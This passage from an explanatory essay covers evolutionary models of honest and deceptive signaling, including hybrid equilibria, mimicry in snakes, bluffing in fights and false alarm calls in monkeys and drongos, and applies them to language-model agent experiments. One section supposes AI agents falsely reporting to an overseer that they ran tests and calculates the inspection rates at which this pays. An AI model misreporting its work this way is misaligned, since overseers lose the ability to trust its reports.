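Raising the client's loss does reduce lying. When d goes from 1 to 3, clients begin to lose money on claimants, so more of them hire no one. Lying stops being profitable and becomes rarer until clients break even again. Trust then returns to its old level, because c_W hasn't changed. In each case, changing one side's payoffs ends up changing the other side's behavior.

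A larger share x of strong workers allows more lying, much as a harmless mimic can be more common where the dangerous species it imitates is common. The share of claims that are true stays at d/(b + d), whatever x is. With b = d, raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the lie rate from 0.43 to 0.67, but half of the claims are true in both cases.

The lie rate reaches 1 at x = 0.5, where x·b equals (1 − x)·d and clients break even if they hire without regard to claims. Above that point, clients profit from hiring claimants even if every weak worker lies, so nothing limits lying and claims stop carrying information. Clients who also hire silent workers then do no worse than the others, and if such clients become common, workers can save the cost of claiming by staying silent. The population ends up in a pooling equilibrium in which workers get jobs regardless of their strength.

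All of this depends on clients evolving too. If an experimenter fixed the clients to hire half of all claimants, weak workers would evolve to lie when c_W was below 0.5 and to stay silent when it was above. The lie rate would then depend on the cost of lying and not on the client's loss.

### Why populations may cycle

*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, by Patrick Kane and Kevin Zollman (2015), compares the conflict behind such mixtures to matching pennies. In that game, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

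Under the replicator dynamics, the mixture in the hiring game changes as follows:

rate of change of L = (1 − x)·L(1 − L)·(h − c_W)

rate of change of h = h(1 − h)·(x·b − (1 − x)L·d)

Lying spreads while h is above c_W, and trust spreads while L is below its equilibrium value. With x = 0.3, b = d = 1 and c_W = 0.4, this produces four phases.

| Lie rate | Share of claimants hired | Lying | Trust |
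|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | Above 0.4 | Rises | Rises |
| Above 0.43 | Above 0.4 | Rises | Falls |
| Above 0.43 | Below 0.4 | Falls | Falls |
| Below 0.43 | Below 0.4 | Falls | Rises |

The population goes through these phases in order and returns to where it started. If baseline fitness is 1, a small cycle around this equilibrium takes about 40 generations. An experiment as short as the 25-round arithmetic market could end partway through a cycle, so its final lie rate would depend on when it stopped.

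Averages over a complete cycle are more useful, because the formulas predict these long-run averages even in a population that never settles down. Dividing the first equation by L(1 − L) gives the rate of change of the log-odds of lying, ln(L/(1 − L)), which is (1 − x)(h − c_W). The log-odds return to their starting value over a full cycle, so h must average exactly c_W. By the same reasoning, L averages x·b/((1 − x)·d).

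Whether a population settles at a mixture depends on how its members change strategies. Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, studied a simplified version of Spence's job market. Workers either buy an education or don't, and employers either base pay on education or offer everyone the same average wage. The game has a hybrid equilibrium when education costs low-ability workers less than the extra wage it can bring. At this equilibrium, as in the hiring game, a higher cost makes employers base pay on education more often but leaves the workers' mix unchanged. Under the replicator dynamics, populations near the equilibrium never stop cycling. But when a small fraction of agents at a time switch to whatever strategy is currently best, the population settles at the mixture.

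Mutation has a similar stabilizing effect. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports that adding a small, steady rate of mutation to the replicator dynamics turns the endless cycles into an inward spiral. The paper also describes games in which sender and receiver have completely opposed interests. Signals carry no information at equilibrium in these games, but populations may never reach it. They can keep changing chaotically, with informative signals appearing and breaking down again.

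These models treat a population as infinitely large, which removes the effects of chance. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) instead simulated individual senders and receivers. Each agent inherited a probability of signaling or responding, which mutations could shift. The populations moved toward hybrid equilibria, but lying and trust kept swinging irregularly around the predicted values, often widely. Mutation affected the size of the swings, and faster evolution in either senders or receivers could dampen the swings in the other group.

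The data set published with the simulations includes an example setup equivalent to the hiring game with b = d = 1, x = 1/3, c_S = 0.1 and c_W = 0.5. It starts with half of the weak senders lying and receivers believing half of the signals, which is the mixture the formulas give. To decide which equilibrium a population had reached, Chisausky and colleagues ran it for a million generations and averaged its behavior over the last 200,000. Experiments with language models are unlikely to run that long, so experimenters would do better to average over many separate populations.

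### Which equilibrium evolution reaches

A population may be unlikely to reach an equilibrium even if it would stay there once it did. Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that biologists have often confused stability with the likelihood of reaching an equilibrium. Showing that a strategy is evolutionarily stable doesn't show whether evolution would produce it from a different starting point. To estimate how likely each outcome is, researchers simulate a population from many random starting mixes of strategies and count how many lead to it. The set of starting mixes that lead to an equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*.

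In 2010, Huttegger and Zollman applied replicator dynamics to the Sir Philip Sidney game, with separate populations of senders and receivers. Where interests conflicted and signaling reduced fitness enough to keep senders honest, populations were still more likely to evolve pooling than honest signaling. At some settings, fewer than 20% of starting populations became honest. They also found the hybrid equilibrium in versions of the game where signaling reduced fitness less. A population that starts close to this equilibrium stays close. It isn't strictly an evolutionarily stable strategy, because a few extra liars do just as well as everyone else, so selection doesn't immediately remove them.

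In 2013, Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger found hybrid equilibria in other signaling games. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), partial honesty in their model was stable with both cheap and costly signals, and simulated populations could reach it. This avoided the puzzle of how evolution could arrive at honest signals so costly that both sides would do better with no signals at all.

Those results came from particular payoffs, so Kane and Zollman drew the payoffs at random. They generated 1,000 versions of the Sidney game with an honest equilibrium and ran each for 10,000 generations from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any populations became honest. They then generated 1,000 games in which signaling reduced the sender's payoff too little for full honesty but a hybrid equilibrium existed. They ran these for 50,000 generations because change near the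 hybrid equilibrium is slow. Populations reached this equilibrium much more often than those in the first set had reached honesty. They were most likely to reach it when the reduction in payoff was small but not close to zero. As the reduction approaches zero, receivers at the hybrid equilibrium respond less and less, until the equilibrium is hard to distinguish from no communication.

In a third set of games, senders could choose between a high-cost signal that would support honesty and a low-cost one that would support only a mixture. In the vast majority of these games, the mixture was more likely than honesty. Wagner found a similar result for the job market, even when the high-cost signal was only 2.5% above the minimum cost needed for honesty. In most of his populations, signals ended up conveying partial information or none.

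The hiring game suggests why costly honesty is hard to reach. When few clients respond to claims, a strong worker gains by claiming only if h is above c_S. In the Sidney game, honest senders and liars pay the same cost, so a signal costly enough to deter liars also deters the first honest senders. Kane and Zollman did find that honesty evolved more often when the signal cost was lower. Wagner's model also has an unstable equilibrium between honesty and pooling. It occurs where the share of employers who heed education equals the cost of education to high-ability workers.

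But c_S and c_W can differ greatly in the hiring game. If c_S is 0 and c_W is above 1, strong workers gain by claiming as soon as any clients respond to claims, and weak workers never gain by lying. Honesty should then evolve from almost any mixed starting population. The simulations are therefore evidence against honesty evolving when c_S is high, but much weaker evidence against it when c_S is low. They also suggest that c_S affects whether honesty evolves, even where it doesn't affect whether honesty lasts.

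Other models of change favor honesty more. Wagner cites a model by Jacobsen, Jensen and Sloth (2001) in which players have limited memories and occasionally make random changes. In the long run, these populations spent almost all their time at an honest equilibrium whenever the game had one. Over shorter periods, the starting point may matter more. Kane and Zollman used one set of equations without mutation or chance, and they caution that they compared the hybrid equilibrium with only one rival explanation of honest signals.

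### Small populations and unusual starting points

Chance can also keep a small population away from its equilibria. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues describe a game with free signals in which the signals carry no information at any equilibrium. The sender always wants the receiver to choose the "high" act, but the receiver wants to choose it only in the high state, which occurs 40% of the time. In each step of the simulation, a new individual replaces an existing one, usually by copying a successful member of the population. When mutations were rare and selection was strong, a small population spent 57% of its time signaling perfectly and only 19% at an equilibrium.

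The payoffs explain this. A sender averages 0.48 when signals are uninformative and 0.88 when everyone is honest, while a liar among honest senders gets 1. Becoming honest therefore gains senders 0.40 on average, but lying to honest senders' receivers gains only 0.12 more, so honesty takes over quickly and breaks down slowly. The effect weakens as the population grows. It should also be weaker in the hiring game, where a weak worker gets nothing by being honest. With free claims and the same 40% share of strong workers, lying would gain a worker 0.6 on average, five times the 0.12 gained here.

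Small populations can also lose a mixture by chance. When trust is at its lowest, the last clients who respond to claims may happen to disappear. Claiming then lowers strong workers' payoffs by c_S and brings them no benefit, so claims disappear too. Claims may not return for a long time, since clients no longer respond to them. Chisausky and colleagues likewise found that signaling did not start easily in populations without it.

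Simulations have produced conflicting results on whether mixtures evolve. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, notes that some earlier simulations of aggressive signals found a rich variety of coexisting strategies, including cheating, while others found none. The differences must have come from the modeling assumptions, since the studies addressed the same question.

There is little evidence from living senders. In their report on the Budapest students, Számadó and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people with conflicting interests developed partly informative signals. The comparison group had shared interests, so the experiment could not show how the cost of signaling affected the outcome.

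A population of language-model agents would probably start with informative claims, as the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment did, rather than a random mix of strategies. An experimenter could also instruct clients to trust claims at first. If c_W is above 1, such a population starts close to the honest equilibrium and should stay there. If c_W is between 0 and 1, it starts far from the hybrid equilibrium, so the first swing should be large. Liars would spread while clients still believed them, and then trust would collapse. The lie rate in those first generations would be a poor estimate of the long-run average.

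Kane and Zollman also warn that a hybrid equilibrium can look like an honest one with some noise, since in both cases most senders of the right kind signal and a few others do too. In the hiring game, an experimenter could distinguish them by changing the payoffs. Tripling the client's loss should cut the lie rate to a third at a hybrid equilibrium, but it would not lower the rate if the false claims were only random errors.

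## Mimicry and bluffing: why liars do best when rare

Lying in the hiring game becomes less profitable as it spreads, because clients stop acting on claims. Animals that imitate dangerous species, as the scarlet kingsnake does, face a similar limit. In 1862 the naturalist Henry Walter Bates described harmless insects in the Amazon valley that looked like foul-tasting ones, a resemblance biologists now call *Batesian mimicry*. A predator that avoids the foul-tasting species also avoids the mimic.

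### How common mimics can become

Suppose that a predator gains 1 by eating a mimic and loses 4 by attacking a member of the noxious species, and that it can't tell them apart. If m is the share of mimics among all the animals with the warning pattern, an attack earns the predator on average

m·1 − (1 − m)·4 = 5m − 4.

A predator that leaves the animal alone gains and loses nothing, so it does better to avoid the pattern unless mimics make up more than 80% of the animals that have it. A predator that attacked 100 such animals would lose 50 if 70 were mimics, but gain 50 if 90 were.

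For a gain g and a loss l, the limit is l/(g + l), which is 50% when the gain and the loss are equal and 95% when the loss is 20 times the gain. The client's break-even condition in the hiring game has the same form, with b in place of l and d in place of g.

In this simple version, protection ends abruptly at the limit. Real predators differ in hunger and experience, so protection should fade more gradually. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which the experimenter offered starlings mealworms, some dipped in bitter quinine. Almost all the untreated mealworms survived when they were rare, but a smaller share survived as they became more common.

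A client that believes a false claim hires the worker and finds out when it bears the loss, but a predator that believes a false warning goes away and never finds out. Only predators that doubt the warning can discover how many mimics there are, so mimics may exceed the limit for some time before predators respond.

### What moves the limit

The limit is higher when the predator has other food available. If it could gain an amount *a* from other prey in the time an attack takes, attacking is worthwhile only when *m* is above (*l* + *a*)/(*g* + *l*). With *g* = 1 and *l* = 4, raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 raises the limit from 80% to 90%. With *a* = 1, the predator has no reason to attack prey with the pattern, however common the mimics are.

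Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, simulated predators that learned the value of a pattern shared by noxious prey and their mimics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the noxious prey had a value of 0.2 and a highly palatable mimic 0.8. Each meal moved a predator's estimate part of the way toward the value of the prey it had just eaten, and forgetting slowly raised the estimate again. The predator attacked only when its estimate was at least as high as the value of the other available food. When that food was as good as the mimic, adding mimics did not increase attacks on the noxious prey, because after one bad meal a predator switched to other food and returned only once it had forgotten, no matter how many mimics it passed.

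The speed of learning made much less difference than the supply of other food. The number of noxious prey also mattered more than their ratio to mimics, since a returning predator ate another noxious one sooner when there were more of them. Honma and colleagues point out that many experiments had missed this because they kept the total number of prey constant. Adding mimics then meant removing noxious prey, and either change could have caused the extra attacks. An experiment with AI agents could have the same flaw if it replaced honest agents with liars.

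Imperfect resemblance usually lowers the limit on the share of mimics, but a dangerous enough species can protect even poor mimics. Suppose all the mimics and one in five of the noxious animals have faded bands. Among 50 mimics and 50 noxious animals, 60 have faded bands, and 83% of these are mimics. If a predator gains 1 by attacking a mimic and loses 4 by attacking a noxious animal, it should attack faded animals when more than 80% of them are mimics. These mimics would therefore be attacked, although they make up only half of all the banded animals. If the loss were 10, the limit would be 91% and the same mimics would be safe.

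### Sea snakes in New Caledonia

Mimicry can maintain two forms of one species if the form that looks dangerous does better than the plain one only while it is rare. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, looked for this in the turtle-headed sea snake, which eats fish eggs and is practically non-venomous. In two bays near Nouméa, about 80% are black, 10% have bright black-and-white bands, and the rest have grey bands that darken with age. Seven highly venomous species with similar bands live in the same bays.

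Every January from 2004 to 2021, teams of 3 to 14 snorkelers caught every snake they saw, gave it a microchip and released it. They made 2,673 captures of 1,427 snakes. A color form's share tended to fall the year after it was unusually common and rise the year after it was unusually rare. This held for all three forms, whether the researchers used percentages or numbers of snakes. They concluded that selection favors whichever form is rare.

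This pattern could also arise by chance. Suppose that exactly 10% of the snakes were banded every year and the divers caught 100 snakes each time. After a catch with 15 banded snakes, the next would include 10 on average, so the banded form would seem to decline after a year in which it had seemed common. The divers caught an estimated 54% of the resident snakes in an average year, so the proportion in a catch could differ by chance from the proportion in the whole population. Shine and colleagues also found no significant variation in the proportions from year to year, which is consistent with most of the changes being sampling error.

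Evidence that the bands deter predators is also indirect. Small fish guarding their nests attack black snakes but ignore or avoid banded ones. However, the survival of marked snakes did not differ by color, so Shine and colleagues suggest that predators mainly attack newborn snakes, before the divers can catch and mark them. They call the evidence for mimicry circumstantial and propose testing the idea with artificial snakes.

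### Other reasons why rarity can pay

Even if selection does favor the rarer sea snakes, mimicry may not be the reason. Falk and colleagues distinguish deceptive mimicry from two other kinds of selection that favor rare forms. In what they call *basic rarity*, a form benefits just from being less common than the other forms. Crows, for example, probably take more of whichever color of adder is common. In *alternative tactics*, some individuals monopolize a resource and others reach it another way. Small male isopods slip past the large males guarding females, but they do worse as more small males compete for the same opportunities.

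Mimicry is distinctive because a mimic's success depends on its numbers relative to the species or sex it imitates. Some female damselflies are colored like males, perhaps to avoid male harassment. If their coloring deceives males, their advantage should depend on how many real males there are for each male-like female. If males just look for the most common kind of female, only the proportions among females should matter, and looking like a male should have no special benefit.

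Falk and colleagues cite the sea snakes as an example of deceptive mimicry, but the survey compared the harmless snakes only with one another. A closer test would check whether the banded harmless snakes do better in years when the ratio of venomous snakes to mimics is higher.

### Coral snakes and their imitators

A study of American snakes compared mimics with the species they imitate. Many harmless snakes have red and black bands like those of venomous coral snakes, but researchers had doubted that this was mimicry because theory seemed to predict that mimics would live only where coral snakes do and would not greatly outnumber them. Yet the California mountain kingsnake lives entirely outside the range of any coral snake, and in many places mimics are more common than coral snakes.

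Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, mapped the ranges of 1,107 snake species, including 78 coral snakes and 133 mimics, partly from almost 300,000 specimen and occurrence records. Areas with many coral snake species had 50% to 100% more mimics than their overall variety of snakes would predict. A family tree of snakes showed at least 19 separate origins of the mimics' coloring. Wherever the researchers could reliably date an origin, it came after coral snakes had arrived.

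Coral snakes therefore seem to explain where and when the pattern evolved, even if a few mimics now live outside the coral snakes' range. The evidence is correlational, and the study counted any American snake with suitable coloring as a mimic, including some that are uniformly red. Some of these may be red for other reasons, but that would not easily explain why they would be concentrated where coral snakes are most diverse.

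The excess of mimics was even larger than earlier researchers had thought. A typical locality had two to six times as many mimic species as coral snake species, and in 70% of the map squares with coral snakes, the records contained more individual mimics than coral snakes. This contradicts the prediction that mimics must be rarer, but it is compatible with the formula above. A ratio of six to one makes 86% of the banded snakes harmless. Avoiding them all is still worthwhile if attacking a coral snake harms a predator more than six times as much as eating a mimic benefits it, and a coral snake's bite can kill. Davis Rabosky and colleagues cite the starling experiment as evidence that mimics can benefit even when they outnumber noxious prey nine to one.

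The researchers were more surprised by how often snakes had lost the banded pattern. Losses were 5.7 times as numerous in the tropics as in the northern temperate zone, although the tropics have the most coral snakes. Mimics may sometimes have become so common there that bands attracted more attacks than they prevented, but the study could not test this.

### Enquist's fighting game

Within a species, a weak animal can imitate a strong one. In 1985 the biologist Magnus Enquist showed that threats that take no effort to make could still be honest, because a bluffer risks provoking an animal that really is strong. Penn and Számadó note that Enquist distinguished these threats, which any animal can give, from indices such as a stag's roar.

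Two animals compete for something worth V. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Each shows signal A or signal B, then chooses whether to attack at once, flee, or wait and attack only if the rival stays. A strong animal always beats a weak one.

An honest animal shows signal A if it is strong and signal B if it is weak. It attacks a rival that shows the same signal. If it is strong and the rival shows B, it gives the rival time to leave. If it is weak and the rival shows A, it flees. A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A. It waits for rivals showing B to leave and flees from rivals showing A. But a strong rival immediately attacks any animal that shows A, so the bluffer is injured even though it flees.

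*Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (Hurd, 1997) sets out the payoffs. C(0) is the cost of fighting an equal, and C(1) is the cost to a weak animal of being attacked by a strong one. The table uses V = 10 and C(0) = 2 and assumes everyone else is honest.

| Weak animal's strategy | Payoff against a strong rival | Payoff against a weak rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
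| Honest | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bluff, if C(1) = 9 | −9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Bluff, if C(1) = 6 | −6 | 10 | 2 |

Honesty is better when ½V − C(0) is greater than V − C(1), which means

C(1) − C(0) > ½V.

The harm from losing to a stronger animal must therefore exceed the harm from an even fight by at least half the value of the prize. Strong animals must also be common enough to make bluffing dangerous. If only one animal in five were strong, C(1) would have to exceed 28 in this example instead of 7.

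Making the threat costly can have the opposite effect to the one Zahavi expected, because strong animals have less to gain from avoiding fights and so are the first to give up a costly threat. A strong animal can avoid this cost by showing B and then fighting. Hurd found that it does better this way once showing A costs more than half as much as beating a weak rival.

### The dispute over bluffers

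In 2000 Szabolcs Számadó argued that honest weak animals and bluffers could coexist in Enquist's game. If C(1) = 6, weak animals benefit from bluffing in an honest population. At that value, if we ignore the small losses from waiting and chasing, a bluffer gains ½ − L more on average than an honest weak animal, where L is the share of weak animals that bluff. As bluffing spreads, bluffers meet one another more often and find fewer honest weak animals to scare off, so bluffing stops spreading when half of the weak animals do it.

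Számadó and Ferenc Szalai simulated the game in 2009 and found many lasting mixtures of honest and dishonest strategies. Steven Hamblin had argued in *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms* (2007), as Huttegger and Zollman later did, that evolution need not take a population to a stable strategy. When he and Peter Hurd ran simulations that began with random or nearly random strategies, no signaling equilibrium evolved, honest or mixed. In 2013 Helgesen and colleagues reached the same conclusion and criticized Szalai and Számadó for allowing only eight strategies and for changing the payoffs.

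One disputed payoff was the one two weak animals get when both flee. Helgesen and colleagues gave each animal half the prize, as in the calculation above. Szalai and Számadó also subtracted the cost of a fight. This lowers the payoff when two bluffers meet, so bluffing stops spreading sooner, when a quarter of the weak animals bluff in the example. It also allows a mixture at any value of C(1) between 3 and 7, instead of only between 5 and 7.

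Számadó returned to the dispute in 2017 with simulations that varied the payoffs, the starting strategies and the range of costs and prizes. Every run allowed new strategies to arise by mutation.

| | Szalai and Számadó | Helgesen and colleagues | Számadó, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible strategies | 8 | 324 | 36 |
| Combinations of costs and prizes | About 10,000 | 12 | 3,000, and the critics' range |
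| Strategies at the start | The same 8 | Random, from all 324 | The original 8, or random from all 36 |
| Strength | Inherited | Assigned afresh for each contest | Inherited |

(The 36 strategies cover the same behavior as the 324, because an animal that stays weak or strong for life never uses half of its rules.)

The critics' payoffs made bluffing rarer but never eliminated it. The starting strategies and the range of costs and prizes mattered more. Populations that began with the original eight strategies often evolved honest signals or a mixture, even when all 36 strategies were possible. Populations that began with random strategies mostly ended up without signals, and random starts reduced honest signaling at least as much as bluffing. Within the critics' range of costs and prizes, signals were rare whatever the starting strategies.

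Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether signaling would begin, rather than whether bluffers could persist once it had. Számadó defends the narrower start by arguing that signals in nature probably grow out of cues, such as the opening moves of a fight, rather than out of random behavior. This is reasonable, but his simulations don't show how common mixtures are in general, because he took the 3,000 combinations from regions where signaling had evolved in the 2009 study. He also treated strength as inherited in every simulation, so he did not test whether assigning it at random, as the critics did and as the hiring game does, makes mixtures less likely.

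The narrow start is probably the better guide for language-model agents, since their claims are likely to be informative from the beginning. If an experiment began with random responses to meaningless symbols, lying might not appear simply because no signal ever acquired a meaning.

Some animals seem to bluff. In several fiddler crab species, males that lose a claw can grow a lighter one that looks normal but is a poorer weapon. Song sparrows sing unusually quietly before they attack. As in Enquist's game, this signal takes little effort and rivals respond aggressively to it. Yet some less aggressive birds use quiet song often, and some aggressive ones seldom do. Számadó suggests that frequency-dependent selection maintains this variation, though nobody appears to have tested that by changing how common the bluffers are.

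A newer model leaves that question open too. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw, 2024) compared signals that also work as weapons with signals that only make an animal look stronger. Both evolved to exaggerated sizes, but the weapons grew larger because they also helped in fights. However, all the animals in a population had the same kind of signal, so the model could not show whether bluffers would persist among honest rivals.

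### Agents that imitate trustworthy agents

The same reasoning predicts that AI agents that imitate trustworthy ones will gain while they are rare and lose as they spread, but only if receivers adjust. Suppose that agents report to an overseer that they have tested their work. Some really have, and others copy the wording without running the tests. An imitator saves 1 by skipping the tests, but loses 4 if an inspection exposes it. If the overseer inspects a share i of the reports, imitation is worth

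(1 − i) − 4i = 1 − 5i,

so it pays until the overseer inspects more than 20% of them.

Suppose also that the overseer inspects a random 5% of the reports, plus an extra share equal to twice the failure rate it found last time. The table compares this overseer with one that always inspects 10%.

| Share of reports that are false | Share that the adjusting overseer inspects | Value of imitation with the adjusting overseer | Value of imitation with a fixed 10% |
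|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 7.5% | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 35% | −0.75 | 0.5 |

With the adjusting overseer, false reports should level off or fluctuate around 7.5%. The other overseer is a *frozen receiver*, whose way of responding stays fixed while the senders evolve. As with clients whose trust is fixed, imitators should take over completely if this overseer inspects 10% of reports and disappear if it inspects 30%. At either rate, liars gain no special advantage from being rare.

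Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford described a similar process in animals in 1991. They argued that when assessing a sender thoroughly takes more effort than the information is worth, receivers will settle for signals that are easier to assess but less reliable. Cheating stays rare because receivers gain more from occasional probing as cheats become more common.

An overseer should tolerate far fewer imitators than a bird that might meet a coral snake, because the bird risks death if it doubts a true warning, while the overseer only wastes an inspection if it doubts an honest report. If the benefit of catching a false report is 20 times the effort of an inspection, inspecting is worthwhile once more than 5% of reports are false.

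The overseer also has to respond to the share of inspected reports that are false, not the number. If 100 of 1,000 reports are false, inspecting ten at random will reveal one false report on average, while inspecting 200 will reveal 20. An overseer that relied on the number could inspect few reports, find few false ones, and wrongly conclude that the agents were honest. Similarly, a predator that heeds every warning learns little about which warnings are false.

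Imitators might also do worse as they spread because they compete with one another for a limited number of jobs. That would make imitation an alternative tactic in Falk and colleagues' terms. An experimenter could check by adding honest agents, and jobs in proportion to the total number of agents, while holding the number of imitators constant. If receivers' distrust was holding the imitators back, their success should recover as the failure rate falls. With a frozen receiver, their success should not change. Tests that fix the share of liars can measure the same effect directly.

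Honest agents also lose if receivers become suspicious of everyone, so they would benefit from a new way to show that they had done the work. Biologists have asked why noxious species don't escape their mimics by changing their signals. As Honma and colleagues report, the usual answer is that a mimic gains more from a closer resemblance than the noxious species gains from a change. Language-model agents could probably copy a new phrase or format within a generation, so honest agents would gain little from one unless imitators found it hard to produce.

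## Doubt, checking, punishment and reputation

A predator that avoids every banded snake never learns which ones are harmless. Some other receivers can hear a difference between true and false signals, though not reliably. Others can spend effort to check a signal, attack a liar, or refuse to deal with it again. How much lying remains depends largely on how burdensome these defenses are for the receiver.

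### Two ways to be wrong

A receiver that is unsure about a signal can make two mistakes. It can ignore a true signal (a *miss*, in signal detection theory) or respond when there isn't one (a *false alarm*). In *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?*, the biologist R. Haven Wiley argues that both honesty and deception are stable features of noisy communication.

A receiver can't reduce both mistakes just by becoming more or less cautious. Suppose that alarm calls vary in urgency. True calls average 1 on some scale and deceptive ones average 0, but each kind varies with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap widely. A listener flees when a call's urgency is above some threshold. If it lowers the threshold, it misses fewer predators but flees more often for nothing. Its best threshold is

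0.5 + ln((1 − p) / (p·M)),

where p is the share of calls that are true and M is how many times worse a miss is than a needless flight.

| Share of calls that are true (p) | Harm of a miss (M) | True calls the listener ignores | Deceptive calls that make it flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 3 | 5% | 73% |
| 50% | 20 | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 10% | 20 | 10% | 62% |

In the third row, the listener flees at nearly every deceptive call even though it can hear a difference, because ignoring calls that sound deceptive would occasionally get it killed. If true and deceptive calls sounded identical, the limit on mimics would apply to lies too. With M = 100, the listener should flee at every call even if 98% of them are lies.

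Conversely, when d is much larger than b, a client in the hiring game does best to demand strong evidence of skill, and so turns away many strong workers.

### Monkeys and birds that cry wolf

Tufted capuchins in Argentina's Iguazú National Park give a hiccuping call when they see a cat or a snake. Low-ranking monkeys also give it when dominant ones are guarding food. In Wheeler's *Monkeys crying wolf?* (2009), the experimenter put pieces of banana on platforms in the trees. According to Discover's *Do Tricky Monkeys Lie to Their Companions to Snag More Bananas?*, alarm calls became ten times as frequent as normal, only low-ranking monkeys gave them, and dominant monkeys fled the platform about 40% of the time.

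In a later study by Wheeler, monkeys ignored 70.5% of the calls they heard while competing for food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, tested whether monkeys could tell from the sound that these calls were false. After they accounted for differences between individual callers, a statistical classifier matched 37% of calls to the right context, compared with 33% by guessing. When they played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food, 11 of 12 reacted to a deceptive call and 10 of 12 to a real one.

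The monkeys therefore seem to judge the situation rather than the sound. An alarm near a pile of bananas is less likely to be true, which lowers p, and fleeing from it means losing the bananas, which lowers M. Both changes should make a listener more skeptical, and the playbacks can't separate their effects. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt also note that competing monkeys might ignore all signals.

Not every species shows this skepticism. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that apparently deceptive alarms were more common when competition was high, but listeners also responded most often then. The call may be a general alert or a sign of distress, in which case listeners had less reason to doubt it.

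Fork-tailed drongos in the Kalahari Desert deceive their neighbors despite the neighbors' skepticism. These birds follow pied babblers and meerkats and give true alarms when a predator approaches, so their neighbors can spend less time on watch. But when a neighbor finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take whatever the victim drops. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, watched 64 drongos try to steal food 688 times. Stolen food made up 23% of what the birds ate.

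Victims do learn to respond less to a repeated alarm. When the researchers played the same alarm to babblers three times, 20 minutes apart, the babblers returned to feeding sooner after the third call than after the first. When the third call was of a different type, they stayed away as long as before. Individual drongos have 9 to 32 types of alarm call, many of which imitate other species. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their call 74% of the time. After a failure, those that changed the call were more likely to succeed than those that repeated it.

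A drongo's victims lose trust in a particular call rather than in the drongo itself. Clients that learned to distrust a particular boast would have the same weakness, because a language model can reword a boast indefinitely. Flower and colleagues suggest that species able to recognize individual callers could judge each one by its record across all its calls. Selection might then favor drongos that disguise who they are.

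### The price of a check

Suppose that claims in the hiring game are free (c_W = 0), but a client can pay k to check whether a claim is true before hiring. A liar that fails the check loses the job and pays a fine, F. As in the mixture without checking, two strategies can coexist only if they do equally well.

1. Let q be the share of claims that are false. A client that hires without checking loses q·d on average to liars. A client that checks loses k each time. Both kinds of client can persist only if q·d = k, so q = k/d.
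2. Let v be the share of claims that clients check. A liar gets 1 if the client doesn't check and −F if it does, which averages (1 − v) − v·F. A weak worker that stays silent gets 0. Both kinds of worker can persist only if v = 1/(1 + F).
3. A strong worker gets the job whether or not the client checks, so strong workers always claim.

With k = 0.1 and d = 1, 10% of claims are false whether the fine is 1 or 4. Raising the fine from 1 to 4 reduces the share of claims that clients check from 50% to 20%. The table gives the results for 100 workers, 30 of them strong.

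| k | d | F | Claims that are false | Claims that clients check | Weak workers who claim | Weak workers who get jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Raising the fine reduces lying only at first, as does raising the cost of lying in the mixture without checking. Once liars are rarer, clients that skip checks do better and multiply, and lying returns to its old level. The only lasting effects of the larger fine are that clients check less often and more liars get jobs than before. To reduce lying for good, an experimenter would have to make checks cheaper or bad hires more harmful.

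Checking can make claims worth listening to even when they take nothing to make. Strangers who can't check such claims learn nothing from them. Here, where clients can check and b = 1, a client earns 0.8 on average from each claim it receives. Checking helps as long as k, the amount a client gives up to check a claim, is below bd/(b + d), which is 0.5 when b and d are both 1. If k is higher than that, clients do better to hire no one.

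Real checks, like listeners, pass some liars and fail some honest workers. If a check catches only half of the liars, it is worth half as much to the client, so the share of false claims doubles from 10% to 20%. With F = 4, clients then check 40% of claims instead of 20%. If a check catches every liar but also fails 5% of strong workers, clients lose some good hires by checking, and the share of false claims rises from 10% to 14%.

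### Audits at a fixed rate

The result is very different if someone fixes the rate of checking in advance. A liar still gets (1 − v) − v·F on average, but v no longer responds to the amount of lying. Lying stops when

F > (1 − v)/v.

| Share of claims checked (v) | Fine above which lying stops |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

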